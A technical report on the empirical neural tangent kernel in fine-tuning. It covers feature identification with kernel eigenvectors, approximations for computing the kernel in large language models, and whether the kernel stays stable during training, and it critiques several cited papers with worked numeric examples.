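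Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether these patterns match features that a trained network uses. The first two tests use small networks that learn addition modulo 29, where the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 29. Researchers already know that such networks solve the task by representing the inputs a and b as sine and cosine waves of various frequencies and combining these into waves of a + b.

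The first network has one hidden layer of 512 units and was trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped from 0% to 100% well after it had fitted the training data, which is called grokking. The eigenvalues of the trained network's kernel form two blocks of 56, the combined size of two families of waves. Lin measured how much each block overlaps with each family, on a scale where 28 is a perfect match. The first block scored 27.5 for the waves of a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves of a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

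The match in the first block was present before training, so it is not evidence of learning. Lin shows that it follows from the architecture and how the network encodes its inputs. One factor in the kernel is zero unless two examples share a value of a or of b, and the symmetry of the task then makes the eigenvectors waves. The second block is more informative because its overlap with the waves of a + b started small and grew during training, fastest around the start of grokking.

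The second network is a one-layer transformer, which uses only a few frequencies, and these differ between training runs. Lin analysed the kernel separately for each weight matrix. In the main run, which used two frequencies, the overlap between the leading eigenvectors for the output matrix and the waves of a + b at those frequencies was 3.97 out of a maximum of 4. In four further runs, the overlap ranged from 55% to 99% of the maximum and was higher in the runs with better test accuracy. However, Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the output matrix is just the representation part, so this result reflects the similarity of the final-layer features, and one could find the same structure without computing gradients.

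The third test uses Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The word after each passage belongs to one of eight parts of speech, with 128 passages for each. For one matrix in each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors of the kernel. As a baseline, Lin used the same number of directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each grammatical feature, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

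| Feature of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features. Across this random draw of passages and three others, it did better in 49 of 55 comparisons, often by a small margin. One eigenvector in layer 16 gave its highest scores to passages that stop just before an infinitive, such as "Lily started to" and "he didn't want to", although the stories are about different things. In this respect, two contexts are similar when the same kind of word is likely to come next.

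Lin balanced the passages by part of speech, which made it a major source of variation among them and favoured this kind of result to some extent. But PCA used the same passages, so the balancing does not explain the kernel's advantage. A more likely reason is that the kernel combines the activations entering a matrix with the effect of that matrix on the output, while PCA uses only the activations.

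Lin describes the findings as correlational. In the addition networks, the eigenvectors match features that the networks are known to use. In Gemma, they match grammatical labels, but Lin has not shown that changing the model along these directions would change its predictions. This Gemma model is also small, and the text is unusually simple.

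## How can the kernel be measured in a large language model?

Lin computed the kernel for one weight matrix at a time. Even one kernel matrix takes a lot of computation when it covers all the parameters of a larger model. Ren and Sutherland point out that it requires multiplying two gradient matrices J for each token in each example. Each J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every parameter.

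The table gives rough sizes at four bytes per number, with the reply lengths used as an example earlier.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about 50,000 | about 128,000 |
| Gradient matrix J for one position | 560 terabytes | 4,100 terabytes |
| Kernel for one pair of positions | 10 gigabytes | 66 gigabytes |
| Kernel between a 20-token and a 15-token reply | 3 terabytes | 20 terabytes |

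A set of 100 such replies has 4,950 pairs, which would take about 15,000 terabytes for Pythia. The arithmetic is also slow, since one pair of positions in Pythia needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, which would take an Nvidia A100 processor half a day at its peak speed.

Some of this computation and storage can be avoided without approximation. All of Pythia's logits depend on the same 2,560 final-layer features, so one can compute the gradients of the features, form the smaller matrix M from the previous section, and multiply it by W on both sides. But the feature gradients for one position still take about 29 terabytes.

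One can also consider fewer positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, uses only the first token of each response, where Proposition 1 applies directly. This avoids comparing pairs of positions but still involves the two large gradient matrices.

### Differentiating the sum of the outputs

Most of the cost comes from taking a separate gradient for every output. The first shortcut is to add up the outputs and take one gradient of the total. If s(x) is the sum of the V logits on x, then

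∇s(x_o) · ∇s(x_u) = 1ᵀ K(x_o, x_u) 1

The right side is the sum of all the entries of K, so a single number replaces a V × V matrix.

Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, divide this number by V, use the result to estimate every diagonal entry of K, and set the other entries to zero. They call it the pseudo-NTK. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, it reduces the memory needed for the kernel from about 1.8 terabytes to 18 gigabytes.

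The estimate is exact if K is a multiple of the identity matrix. In a wide network with random starting weights, K is close to such a multiple because the weights of different outputs are independent and average zero. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks at initialisation, the relative error shrinks as one over the square root of the width.

The proof does not cover trained networks. In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the kernels of practical networks were "very far from being diagonal", and the difference between the approximate and exact kernels, measured in Frobenius norm, seemed to grow during training. Yet kernel regression with the two kernels gave almost identical predictions within 50 passes over the data, which they could not explain. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), which concerns the value of individual training examples,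 cites empirical evidence that the approximation remains effective with pretrained weights.

### LoRA gradients and random projection

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* applies the same sum to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, under the name "the Jacobian-free kernel". The gradient of the sum still has one entry per parameter, which takes about 32 gigabytes per example for Llama-3-8B, so the method shortens the gradient in two further steps.

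The first step is to keep only the gradients of the LoRA matrices, which for Llama-3-8B have about 0.5% as many entries as the full gradient. This involves no approximation if one then fine-tunes with the same LoRA matrices, because the updates change no other parameters. For full fine-tuning, the LoRA kernel is only a substitute for the kernel over all parameters.

A random projection then compresses the remaining 40 million or so entries to 8,192 numbers. Each number is the sum of all the entries after flipping the signs of about half of them, chosen at random. Every example uses the same random signs.

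Multiplying the first compressed number for one example by the first compressed number for another gives a sum with one term for every pair of parameters. In the terms that pair a parameter with itself, the random sign appears twice and cancels. The other terms have random signs, so they tend to average out. The mean of the 8,192 such products is therefore close to the original inner product, with a typical error of about 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. Gradient cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 will almost certainly stay in order, but cosines of 0.300 and 0.305 may not.

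With these steps, computing the gradients takes about six minutes per thousand examples on one A100. The default setup scores 36,000 candidate examples, which takes 3.6 hours and 1.1 gigabytes of storage. Without the projection, the LoRA gradients would fill nearly 6 terabytes.

The paper tests two of the shortcuts with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank all pairs of examples in the same order. The tests cover four models and four domains (finance, medicine, law and depression diagnosis), giving 16 comparisons per shortcut.

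| Comparison | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-outputs kernel against standard kernel | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| With projection against without | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The second row is good evidence for random projection and agrees with the error estimate above. The first row is harder to interpret because its "standard kernel" is the trace of K, the sum of its diagonal entries. The row therefore compares two summaries of K, neither of which is the effect of an update on the model's predictions. Neither row tests whether LoRA gradients rank examples the same way as full gradients.

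### What the sum of the logits misses

The paper's appendix defines the outputs as logits. This is a problem because the sum of the logits measures exactly their common shift, which does not change the softmax probabilities.

In the notation of Proposition 1, A1 = (I − 1πᵀ)1 = 0, because the probabilities sum to one. The entries of G also sum to zero. Let P = I − 11ᵀ/V, the matrix that subtracts the average from a list of V numbers. Then AP = A and PG = G, so

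A K G = A (P K P) G

Only the PKP part of the kernel can change the model's probabilities. Because P1 = 0, the entries of PKP always sum to zero, so this part contributes nothing to the sum-of-outputs kernel.

Three possible kernels for the earlier three-class example illustrate this:

| Kernel K | Sum of entries | Trace | Effect on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 I | 2.4 | 2.4 | as calculated earlier |
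| 0.46 in every entry | 4.14 | 1.38 | none |
| 0.8 I, minus 0.267 in every entry | 0 | 1.6 | the same as for 0.8 I |

The kernel with the largest sum has no effect, and the one with a sum of zero has the same effect as 0.8 I. The trace is also an imperfect measure, since it is positive in the second row.

The sum is informative if K is close to a multiple of the identity. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* argues that the off-diagonal entries are negligible because gradients of different logits are nearly perpendicular. On 100 random examples per task, most cosines between these gradients were below 0.1, and the average was about 0.02.

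However, with 128,000 tokens, each row of K has one diagonal entry and 127,999 off-diagonal ones. If the gradients have similar lengths and the signed cosines average 0.02, the off-diagonal entries add up to about 2,600 times the trace. Their sum would equal the trace at an average cosine of only 0.000008. It is negligible only if positive and negative entries cancel almost perfectly, which small individual cosines do not guarantee.

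The paper's error bound assumes this cancellation by treating the rows of the output matrix W as independent random vectors with mean zero. Under that assumption, and if the layers below respond about equally in all directions, the cross terms for a model with 4,096 features add up to about 2% of the corresponding diagonal terms. But even a slight tendency for all the rows to point the same way would disrupt the cancellation, because it adds a contribution of the same sign to every cross term.

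The paper cites neural collapse to support the assumption. In this pattern, the rows of a well-trained classifier's output matrix, W, become equally long and equally far apart. In the ideal form, these rows sum to zero, which would make the shortcut useless. The method's LoRA matrices leave W frozen, so the kernel has only its gradient part, W M Wᵀ, and the sum of its entries depends on W only through the sum of W's rows. If the rows sum to zero, the kernel's entries do too, whatever the effect of an update.

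One possible explanation for rank correlations above 0.95 is that the kernels for different pairs of examples are roughly multiples of a single matrix. The sum, the trace and the Frobenius norm would then all rank the pairs the same way, even if that matrix is far from diagonal. More generally, the gradient of the summed logits passes through the same layers as the gradients that affect probabilities, so two examples that overlap strongly in one may also overlap strongly in the other. The correlations make the shortcut more credible as a way to rank examples, but a direct test would compare its ranking with the size of AKG.

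The regression results of Mohamadi and colleagues do not settle this either, because their kernel regression uses a squared error, which changes when all the outputs shift by the same amount. The objection applies only when the outputs pass through a softmax.

### Using random vectors instead

Avoiding the all-ones vector takes little extra computation. *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation* (Hazelden, 2025) multiplies the kernel by chosen vectors without ever building it. Computing Kv takes two passes. A backward pass gives the gradient of the sum of the logits on x_u, weighted by the entries of v. A pass of forward-mode differentiation then gives the change in the logits on x_o as the parameters move along that gradient.

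If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the average of vᵀKv is the trace of K, because the off-diagonal terms have random signs and cancel on average. The average squared length of Kv is the squared Frobenius norm of K. A few dozen random vectors may therefore be enough to estimate both quantities, while an exact calculation needs one vector for every output. Hazelden's preferred estimator, Hutch++, improves on simple averaging by first finding the directions in which the kernel is strongest and treating them separately.

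Hazelden trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits. On 512 test images (5,120 outputs), 60 vectors were enough to estimate the Frobenius norm to within about 1%, in about 1% of the time the exact calculation took. The error depends on how much of the kernel lies in a few strong directions, not directly on the number of outputs, so Hazelden expects larger savings in larger models. But the networks in these experiments were tiny compared with language models, whose kernels may be less concentrated.

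For language models, one could also subtract the average from each random vector to remove the common shift. If v is the residual G, the result is KG, the exact first-order effect of the update on the logits. Finding this effect for a single update therefore takes roughly as much compute as a training step and doesn't require estimating the kernel.

### Inferring the kernel from changes in probability

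Ren and Sutherland avoid parameter gradients altogether. They train the model, record how its log-probabilities change, and work backwards to the kernel. The Frobenius norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so Proposition 1 without its remainder gives

‖Δ log π(x_o)‖² ≤ η² ‖A(x_o)‖² ‖K(x_o, x_u)‖² ‖G(x_u, y_u)‖²

Dividing both sides by the norms of A and G gives their measure:

LB = ‖Δ log π(x_o)‖² / (‖A(x_o)‖² ‖G(x_u, y_u)‖²) ≤ η² ‖K(x_o, x_u)‖²

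LB depends only on predictions and labels. The squared norm of A is ‖A‖² = V − 2 + V‖π‖², where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This squared norm rises from V − 1 when all tokens are equally likely to 2V − 2 when one token has probability 1.

The sign of the influence is given by a companion measure, SignDelta, which is the average change in log-probability. For example, LB showed a strong influence of ordinary replies on scrambled ones, and SignDelta showed that it was negative.

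The lower bound LB falls below η²‖K‖² by a different factor for each observed example, so an example with a larger LB than another may still have a smaller kernel. The table shows this for the three-class example, with the same update on x_u and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Prediction on x_o | Kernel K | η²‖K‖² | LB | SignDelta over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.8 I | 0.0192 | 0.0035 | +0.025 |
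| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.75 I | 0.0169 | 0.0039 | −0.051 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.46 in every entry | 0.0190 | 0 | 0 |

The second kernel is weaker than the first but has a higher lower bound, because the model's confidence on x_o makes the log-probabilities of the two unlikely classes fall further. The third is nearly as strong as the first, but its lower bound is zero. The lower bound can also change during training while the kernel stays fixed, because the predictions on both examples change.

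SignDelta has a related problem because, as written, it averages over the whole vocabulary as well as over positions. In the second row it is negative, although the update raises the probability of class 1, the label it was meant to teach. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the average depends mostly on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Averaging only over the tokens that appear in the reply would avoid this and fit how Ren and Sutherland interpret the sign.

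Ren and Sutherland's appendix also leaves it somewhat unclear how they calculated LB. The bound requires G at the updating example x_u, as in Proposition 1 and their description of their code. For a fixed x_u, the norm of G is then the same for every observed example and cannot affect their order. But the appendix writes G with the subscript o in the formula for LB. Subtracting the label of x_u from the prediction on x_o gives an LB of 0.26 for the second row of the table, about 15 times the quantity that LB is supposed to stay below.

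The plotted values of ‖A‖² are also puzzling, because they lie between 230 and 290 while the formula gives 50,000 to 100,000 for Pythia's vocabulary. The square roots of 50,000 and 100,000 are about 224 and 316, so the plot probably shows ‖A‖ rather than ‖A‖². If LB was computed with the plotted values, it would correct too little for differences in the model's confidence.

Finally, the inequality describes one step on one example, but the plots in the appendix show only about 40 or 50 measurements. If these cover one pass of 1,250 updates, the model makes about 25 updates between measurements, training on about 100 examples in batches of four. If all 25 updates push a prediction in the same direction, the total change is about 25 times that of one update and its square about 625 times as large, so LB can exceed η²‖K‖² for any single update. If the updates push in opposite directions, LB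 can be close to zero even though each had a strong effect. Measured this way, LB describes the combined influence of recent training on a type of reply and cannot be attributed to a particular pair of examples.

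## Why expect the kernel to stay stable during fine-tuning?

Researchers use three assumptions to draw conclusions about later updates from an earlier kernel. They differ in how much they permit.

| Assumption | What stays the same | What the initial kernel then predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant kernel | Every entry | The change in logits at every later step, given the residual |
| Directional stability | The matrix as a whole, up to a common factor | The course of training, but not its speed |
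| Relative stability | For each updating example, the order of its influence on other examples | Which observed examples that updating example will affect most |

If the kernel is constant, one can simulate the whole fine-tuning run without computing another gradient, updating only the residual and the adaptation matrix. If the kernel is only directionally stable, the later kernel is close to a positive multiple of the initial one. The change in scale acts like a change in the learning rate, so the model passes through roughly the same predictions, but faster or slower.

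Ren and Sutherland say a constant kernel is sufficient but not necessary for their analysis. They assume relative stability, meaning that for a fixed updating example, the ranking of observed examples by the Frobenius norm of K stays stable. If it does, we can claim, for example, that training on a reply will keep affecting its paraphrases more than it affects a remark about game releases. The ranking does not give the size or direction of the effect.

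A stable ranking is also not enough to calculate the combined effect of fine-tuning on thousands of examples, which is a sum of their individual effects. Suppose one updating example raises a logit on x_o by 3 units and another lowers it by 2. If every kernel entry of the second example doubles, both examples' rankings stay the same, but the net effect changes from +1 to −1.

### A high cosine can hide a reversed ranking

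If the later kernel is an exact positive multiple of the initial one, every ranking stays the same. Real kernels are at best approximately proportional, and the Frobenius cosine is the usual measure of how close they come. It is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It equals 1 when the matrices are positive multiples of each other.

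The table shows an initial kernel for three examples with one output each and three kernels that might replace it. All diagonal entries are 1.

| Kernel | K12 | K13 | K23 | Cosine with the initial kernel | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 | |
| K12 and K13 swapped | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.997 | reversed for example 1 |
| All entries equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 | none left |
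| Weak off-diagonal entries | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.785 | unchanged |

Example 1 influences example 2 more than it influences example 3 before the swap, and less afterwards. The cosine between the two kernels is still 0.997, because every entry is large and positive in both and this common part dominates the sum. The rankings depend on the small differences between entries. Across the three off-diagonal entries, the correlation between the initial and swapped kernels is −1. In the last row, the cosine is much lower, but the rankings for all three examples are unchanged.

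In a larger kernel, the cosine can stay high despite more such swaps. With 100 examples and off-diagonal entries near 0.85, one swap lowers the cosine by less than 0.000003, so a cosine of 0.997 is compatible with nearly a thousand of them. Language models may well have a large common part of this kind, since Tomihari found that the features of unrelated prompts point in similar directions. A test of relative stability therefore has to compare the rankings separately for each updating example.

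### Why the kernel barely moves in a very wide network

The constant kernel of Jacot and colleagues is possible because a wide network can change its output by moving many parameters a very small distance each. One can see this by widening the two-parameter network from the start of this report to n hidden units:

f(x) = [a₁(x₁ + b₁x₂) + … + a_n(x₁ + b_n x₂)] / √n

Suppose every a starts at 1 and every b at 0. The kernel between any two given inputs then doesn't depend on width. Between (2, 1) and (3, 1), for instance, it is always 7. We take one step on (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1 and a target one unit above the current output, so the residual is −1.

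| Hidden units | Movement of each a | Change in output on (2, 1) | Kernel of (2, 1) and (3, 1) afterwards | Kernel of (2, 1) and (−1, 2) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 7.95 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.502 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.5002 | 7.009 | 0.011 |

With 10,000 units, each parameter has a hundredth of its former gradient and moves a hundredth as far, but there are 10,000 times as many parameters, so the output still changes by about 0.5. The kernel is a sum over hidden units, and each unit's share depends only on its own two parameters. Those have hardly moved, so the kernel hardly changes.

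All the parameters together travel the same distance, 0.22, at every width. What shrinks is the rate at which the gradients change along the way. An inequality in the appendix of Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, separates the two quantities:

‖K_new − K_old‖ ≤ 2 Lip(f) Lip(∇f) ‖θ_new − θ_old‖

Here Lip(f) is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the parameters move, and Lip(∇f) is the fastest rate at which the gradients can change. The kernel is therefore stable if the gradients change slowly or if the parameters do not move far. The inequality holds around any starting point, including pretrained weights, as long as both constants apply throughout the region that training crosses. In the width argument, Lip(∇f) is small because the network is wide. Other arguments for stability in fine-tuning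 rely on the parameters staying close to their starting point.

### Why the argument does not transfer directly to pretrained weights

In the widened network, Lip(∇f) is small because every hidden unit contributes an equally small share of the output. Independent random starting weights have a similar effect in a real network. But pretraining adjusts all the weights together, and the shares may not stay small. If one hidden unit out of 10,000 produced the whole output, the kernel would again rise to 7.95.

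*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (February 2026) proves that a pretrained transformer's kernel drifts by at most order 1/√n throughout fine-tuning, where n is the network's width. Pretraining from random Gaussian weights ends within a distance of order 1/√n of those weights, so any point close to the pretrained weights is also close to the random ones. The limits on how fast the gradients change near the random weights therefore also apply near the pretrained weights. The drift adds an error term that accumulates with training time, which is one of the theory's reasons for stopping after a few passes over the data.

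In the first step of that proof, pretraining is almost lazy, meaning that the weights barely move from their random starting point. The model's kernel is then nearly that of a random network, so the theory leaves out the learned structure that makes the empirical kernel useful for fine-tuning. The theory also covers a squared-error regression task, a transformer without positional encoding, and attention scores divided by the head dimension instead of the usual square root of it. The proof depends on this change in scaling.

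Whether a wide network is lazy depends on such scaling choices. Suppose the widened network divides its output by n instead of √n and has a learning rate n times larger. Then, at every width, each a moves by 0.2, the output on (2, 1) rises by 0.52, and the kernel (multiplied by n to offset the new scaling) goes from 7 to 7.95. The kernel therefore changes even at infinite width.

Yang and Hu worked out in 2021 which combinations of starting variance, multipliers and learning rates lead to a fixed kernel and which let the network learn new features. Their maximal update parametrisation moves every weight matrix as much as possible without making the network unstable. Malladi and colleagues say that later work extended it to transformers trained with Adam and found that the best settings for a small model carry over to a wider one, which markedly improved pretraining. They accept that the gradients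 of large models change during pretraining.

This parametrisation also shows that small movements of individual weights are not enough for a stable kernel. In a hidden weight matrix, each entry starts at a size of about 1/√n and pretraining changes it by only about 1/n, so the relative change vanishes as the network widens. Because the starting entries are random, the terms in a unit's weighted sum of n ordinary-sized inputs largely cancel, leaving a total of order 1. The changes to the entries line up with the inputs, so their n contributions of size about 1/n add up to order 1 as well, and the unit's value changes substantially.

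### Starting close to the answer

Malladi and colleagues give an argument that allows for feature learning in pretraining. They say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties:

- **Linearisation:** at each step, the change in output is close to the current gradient times the change in parameters.
- **Fixed features:** the gradient at each step is close to the gradient before fine-tuning.

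Linearisation only requires the remainder in Proposition 1 to be small. The fixed-features condition also requires the kernel to stay constant. In the formal version, both conditions hold in the limit of infinite width, and the change in each weight matrix's gradient must vanish relative to that matrix's largest gradient across all inputs.

The main condition is that the task is "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that before any fine-tuning, the residual on every example of the task goes to zero as the network gets wider. An infinitely wide pretrained model would therefore already solve the task.

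The prompt makes this plausible. RoBERTa learned in pretraining to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the logits for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The task then becomes a special case of pretraining, and wider models should be better at it. The usual alternative is to add a new classifier layer with random weights. That layer's initial errors do not shrink as the pretrained network gets wider, so the condition cannot hold.

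The theorem says that fine-tuning with a prompt has both properties if the task is natural and the network meets some technical conditions. Its outputs must stay bounded as it widens, fine-tuning must be able to change them, and its computation must consist of matrix products, averages and functions applied entry by entry, which covers transformers. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the largest residual shrinks with width as 1/n^p, for some positive p. One step changes the outputs in proportion to the residual. That can change the residual only by a similar amount, so it remains of order 1/n^p over any fixed number of steps.
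2. In a gradient step, the residual multiplies the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a residual of order 1/n^p is therefore equivalent to training with an ordinary residual and a learning rate smaller by a factor of n^p.
3. By Yang and Hu's results, a network learns features only at the largest learning rates that keep it stable. Any reduction by a power of the width moves it into the regime with a fixed kernel.

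Malladi and colleagues illustrate this by training two layers of a three-layer linear network. The change in output after one step has three terms, two proportional to the residual and one proportional to its square. In pretraining, the residual is of order 1, so all three terms matter. In fine-tuning on a natural task, the squared term becomes negligible next to the others.

The original two-parameter network behaves in the same way. With a target of 2.1 instead of 3, the residual on (2, 1) is −0.1. The kernel between (2, 1) and (3, 1) then rises from 7 to 7.09, the same rise as with 100 hidden units and a residual of −1, but the output rises by only 0.05 instead of 0.52. The kernel is stable here because there is little left to learn, and in the theorem's limit the change in output from fine-tuning goes to zero. The theorem describes the form of this vanishing change, and experiments have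 to show whether a useful amount of fine-tuning has the same form. Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour on eight of 14 classification tasks.

They also checked whether residuals shrink with width by comparing RoBERTa-base (width 768) with RoBERTa-large (width 1,024) before fine-tuning. Across nine two-way tasks, the larger model's average residual was lower on four, higher on three and the same on two. Both models had a mean residual of 0.41 over the tasks; giving each label equal probability would produce 0.5. These results don't support the condition that residuals shrink with width, but the evidence is weak because the widths differ by only a third and the larger model is also deeper.

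The theorem also applies to models that generate text from left to right, but its condition seems impossible to meet for open-ended replies. In the cigarette conversation, a good reply could begin "You mentioned" or "You brought up". A model that predicts text well has to split its probability between "mentioned" and "brought", whatever its width, so the residual at the second word cannot go to zero. The argument is therefore much more convincing for classification with a short, fixed answer than for the conversational fine-tuning that Ren and Sutherland study.

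Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning if full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour and the added matrices have high enough rank. These matrices, B and A, enter the model as a product, and at the start B is zero and A is random. While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero and the gradient for B is a random projection of the full gradient, which roughly preserves inner products. The proof treats B as staying at zero. In practice B grows, so A also starts to contribute to the kernel, a source of change that full fine-tuning lacks.

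### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

One can also keep the parameters close to their starting point by force. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ‖f(X) − Y‖² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

X stands for the fine-tuning inputs, Y for their targets, θ₀ for the pretrained parameters and λ for the strength of the penalty. Let E be the length of the pretrained model's error, ‖f₀(X) − Y‖. For training in very small steps, up to time t, they prove that

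‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 Lip(f) E (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Without the penalty, the right side becomes 2 Lip(f) E t and grows for as long as training continues. With it, the distance never exceeds 2 Lip(f) E / λ. Combining this with their inequality for the kernel gives

‖K_t − K_0‖ ≤ 4 Lip(f)² Lip(∇f) E / λ

at all times, provided λ is large enough to keep the parameters in the region where the two constants hold. A strong enough penalty therefore makes the kernel as nearly constant as one likes.

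Their main theorem concerns a different comparison, between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised counterpart. The linearised model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around θ₀, so its kernel is constant by construction. The bound on the difference is

‖f_t(X) − f_lin,t(X)‖ ≤ 2 Lip(f)² E (4 Lip(∇f) E / λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

This bound is weaker than it first appears, because it keeps growing with training time however large λ is. If E and both constants are 1, then at t = 1 the bound is 3.7 for λ = 1 and 2.5 for λ = 10, and it approaches 2 as λ increases further. Two models whose errors have not grown are each within 1 of the targets, so they differ by at most 2 anyway, and the bound adds no information at t = 1. At t = 0.1 the bound is informative, but a penalty of λ = 10 loosens it from 0.04 to 0.10. This happens because the linearised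 model in the proof trains without the penalty, so a very strong penalty holds the real model at its starting point while the linearised one fits the data.

A strong penalty also reduces accuracy. When Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, setting λ = 50 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6% at judging whether sentences are grammatical, and from 91.6% to 89.3% on film reviews. Penalties of up to 10 made little difference. They trained with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, while the theorems assume squared error and plain gradient descent. They also switched the penalty off where it would work against reducing the loss, whereas the bounds on the outputs assume a constant λ.

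These results give a way to make the kernel stable, but they don't show that it is stable in ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty. Without it, stability depends on how far the parameters move and how quickly the gradients change around the pretrained weights. The theory doesn't provide either number for a given language model.

### What directional stability guarantees

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* takes directional stability as a premise, on the strength of measured cosines above 0.99 in two models with 8 billion parameters, and proves what follows from it. Suppose the cosine between K_t and K_0 stays at or above 1 − ε throughout training. One can split the later kernel into a multiple of the initial kernel and a remainder perpendicular to it:

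K_t = a(t) K_0 + R(t)

The factor a(t) only changes the speed of training, so one can absorb it into a new time variable u that runs faster when the kernel has grown and slower when it has shrunk. Measured in u, the outputs change at the rate

df/du = −η K_0 G + Δ, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ η ‖K_0‖ ‖G‖ √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

K_0 covers all pairs of training examples, and G contains the examples' residuals. The term −ηK_0G is what a constant kernel would give, and Δ is the perturbation from the change in the kernel's direction.

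| Cosine with the initial kernel | Perturbation factor |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 33% |

The perturbation shrinks only with the square root of ε, so it can be sizeable even when the cosine is close to 1. At a cosine of 0.99, the bound is about 14% at every step. The theorem does not bound the total error at the end of training, and the perturbations may cancel or add up over the steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent in very small steps, so it does not directly cover Adam.

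The percentages are fractions of η‖K_0‖‖G‖, the largest change that a kernel and a residual of those sizes could produce. The actual change can be far smaller, and then the permitted error can exceed it. In the kernel for three examples, suppose the residuals push example 2 up by one unit and example 3 down by one. Per unit of learning rate, the outputs change as follows:

| Kernel | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
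|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| K12 and K13 swapped | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The cosine of 0.997 gives a perturbation factor of 7.4%. That percentage of the largest possible change is 0.28, which exceeds the length of the whole change under the initial kernel, 0.23. So the swap can reverse the effect on example 1, as it does here, without contradicting the theorem. Such cases should become more common as training goes on, because gradient descent first removes the errors along the kernel's leading eigenvectors and leaves those in directions where its eigenvalues are small.

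The paper cites the theorem to justify choosing training data by the initial kernel. It scores each candidate example by its average kernel value with the target-domain examples and keeps the highest-scoring candidates. This choice depends on the order of the scores, and a high cosine does not guarantee that the order will be preserved. Averaging over many target examples helps because unrelated changes in individual kernel entries partly cancel. However, if a candidate's influence rises or falls on most target examples together, its rank can change while the cosine stays close to 1.

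## What did the first checks find, on MNIST and small language models?

Ren and Sutherland tested relative stability in two ways in an appendix to their paper. For a small image classifier, they computed the kernel and tracked its norm through training. This would take too much computation for language models, so there they inferred the strength of influence from changes in probability. They therefore measured the kernel directly only in a network very unlike a language model, and their evidence about the kernel in language models is indirect.

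### The kernel between handwritten digits

Ren and Sutherland trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, to classify MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They first illustrated a single update on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effect visible. The update raised the probability of "4" on another image of a 4 and also on an image of a 9, where "4" is the wrong answer. The prediction on an image of a 0 hardly changed. Over many updates, the probability of "9" rose on images of 4s. Similar increases appeared for 3 and 5, and for 5 and 8.

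Such effects can only build up if the kernel between 4s and 9s stays relatively large. To check this, they picked 20 images of each digit and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data). After each epoch they made three calculations:

1. They computed the 10 × 10 kernel for every ordered pair of the 200 images, 40,000 matrices in all.
2. They reduced each matrix to its Frobenius norm.
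3. They averaged the norms over all pairs with the same two digits, which leaves a table with ten rows and ten columns.

Nine plots show the results, one for each updating digit from 1 to 9, with a line for each observed digit. After about 30 unsettled epochs, the order of the lines is fairly steady, though the norms still change a lot. The kernel stays relatively strong between 4 and 9 and between 5 and 8. Ren and Sutherland also see a clear pattern for unlike pairs, such as 6 and 7 or 2 and 5, presumably that their influence on each other stays weak.

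These results support assuming relative stability rather than a constant kernel. If the kernel were constant, all the lines would be flat, and they are not. The long middle stretch of training is the most useful evidence, because the kernel changes substantially there while its ordering mostly stays the same.

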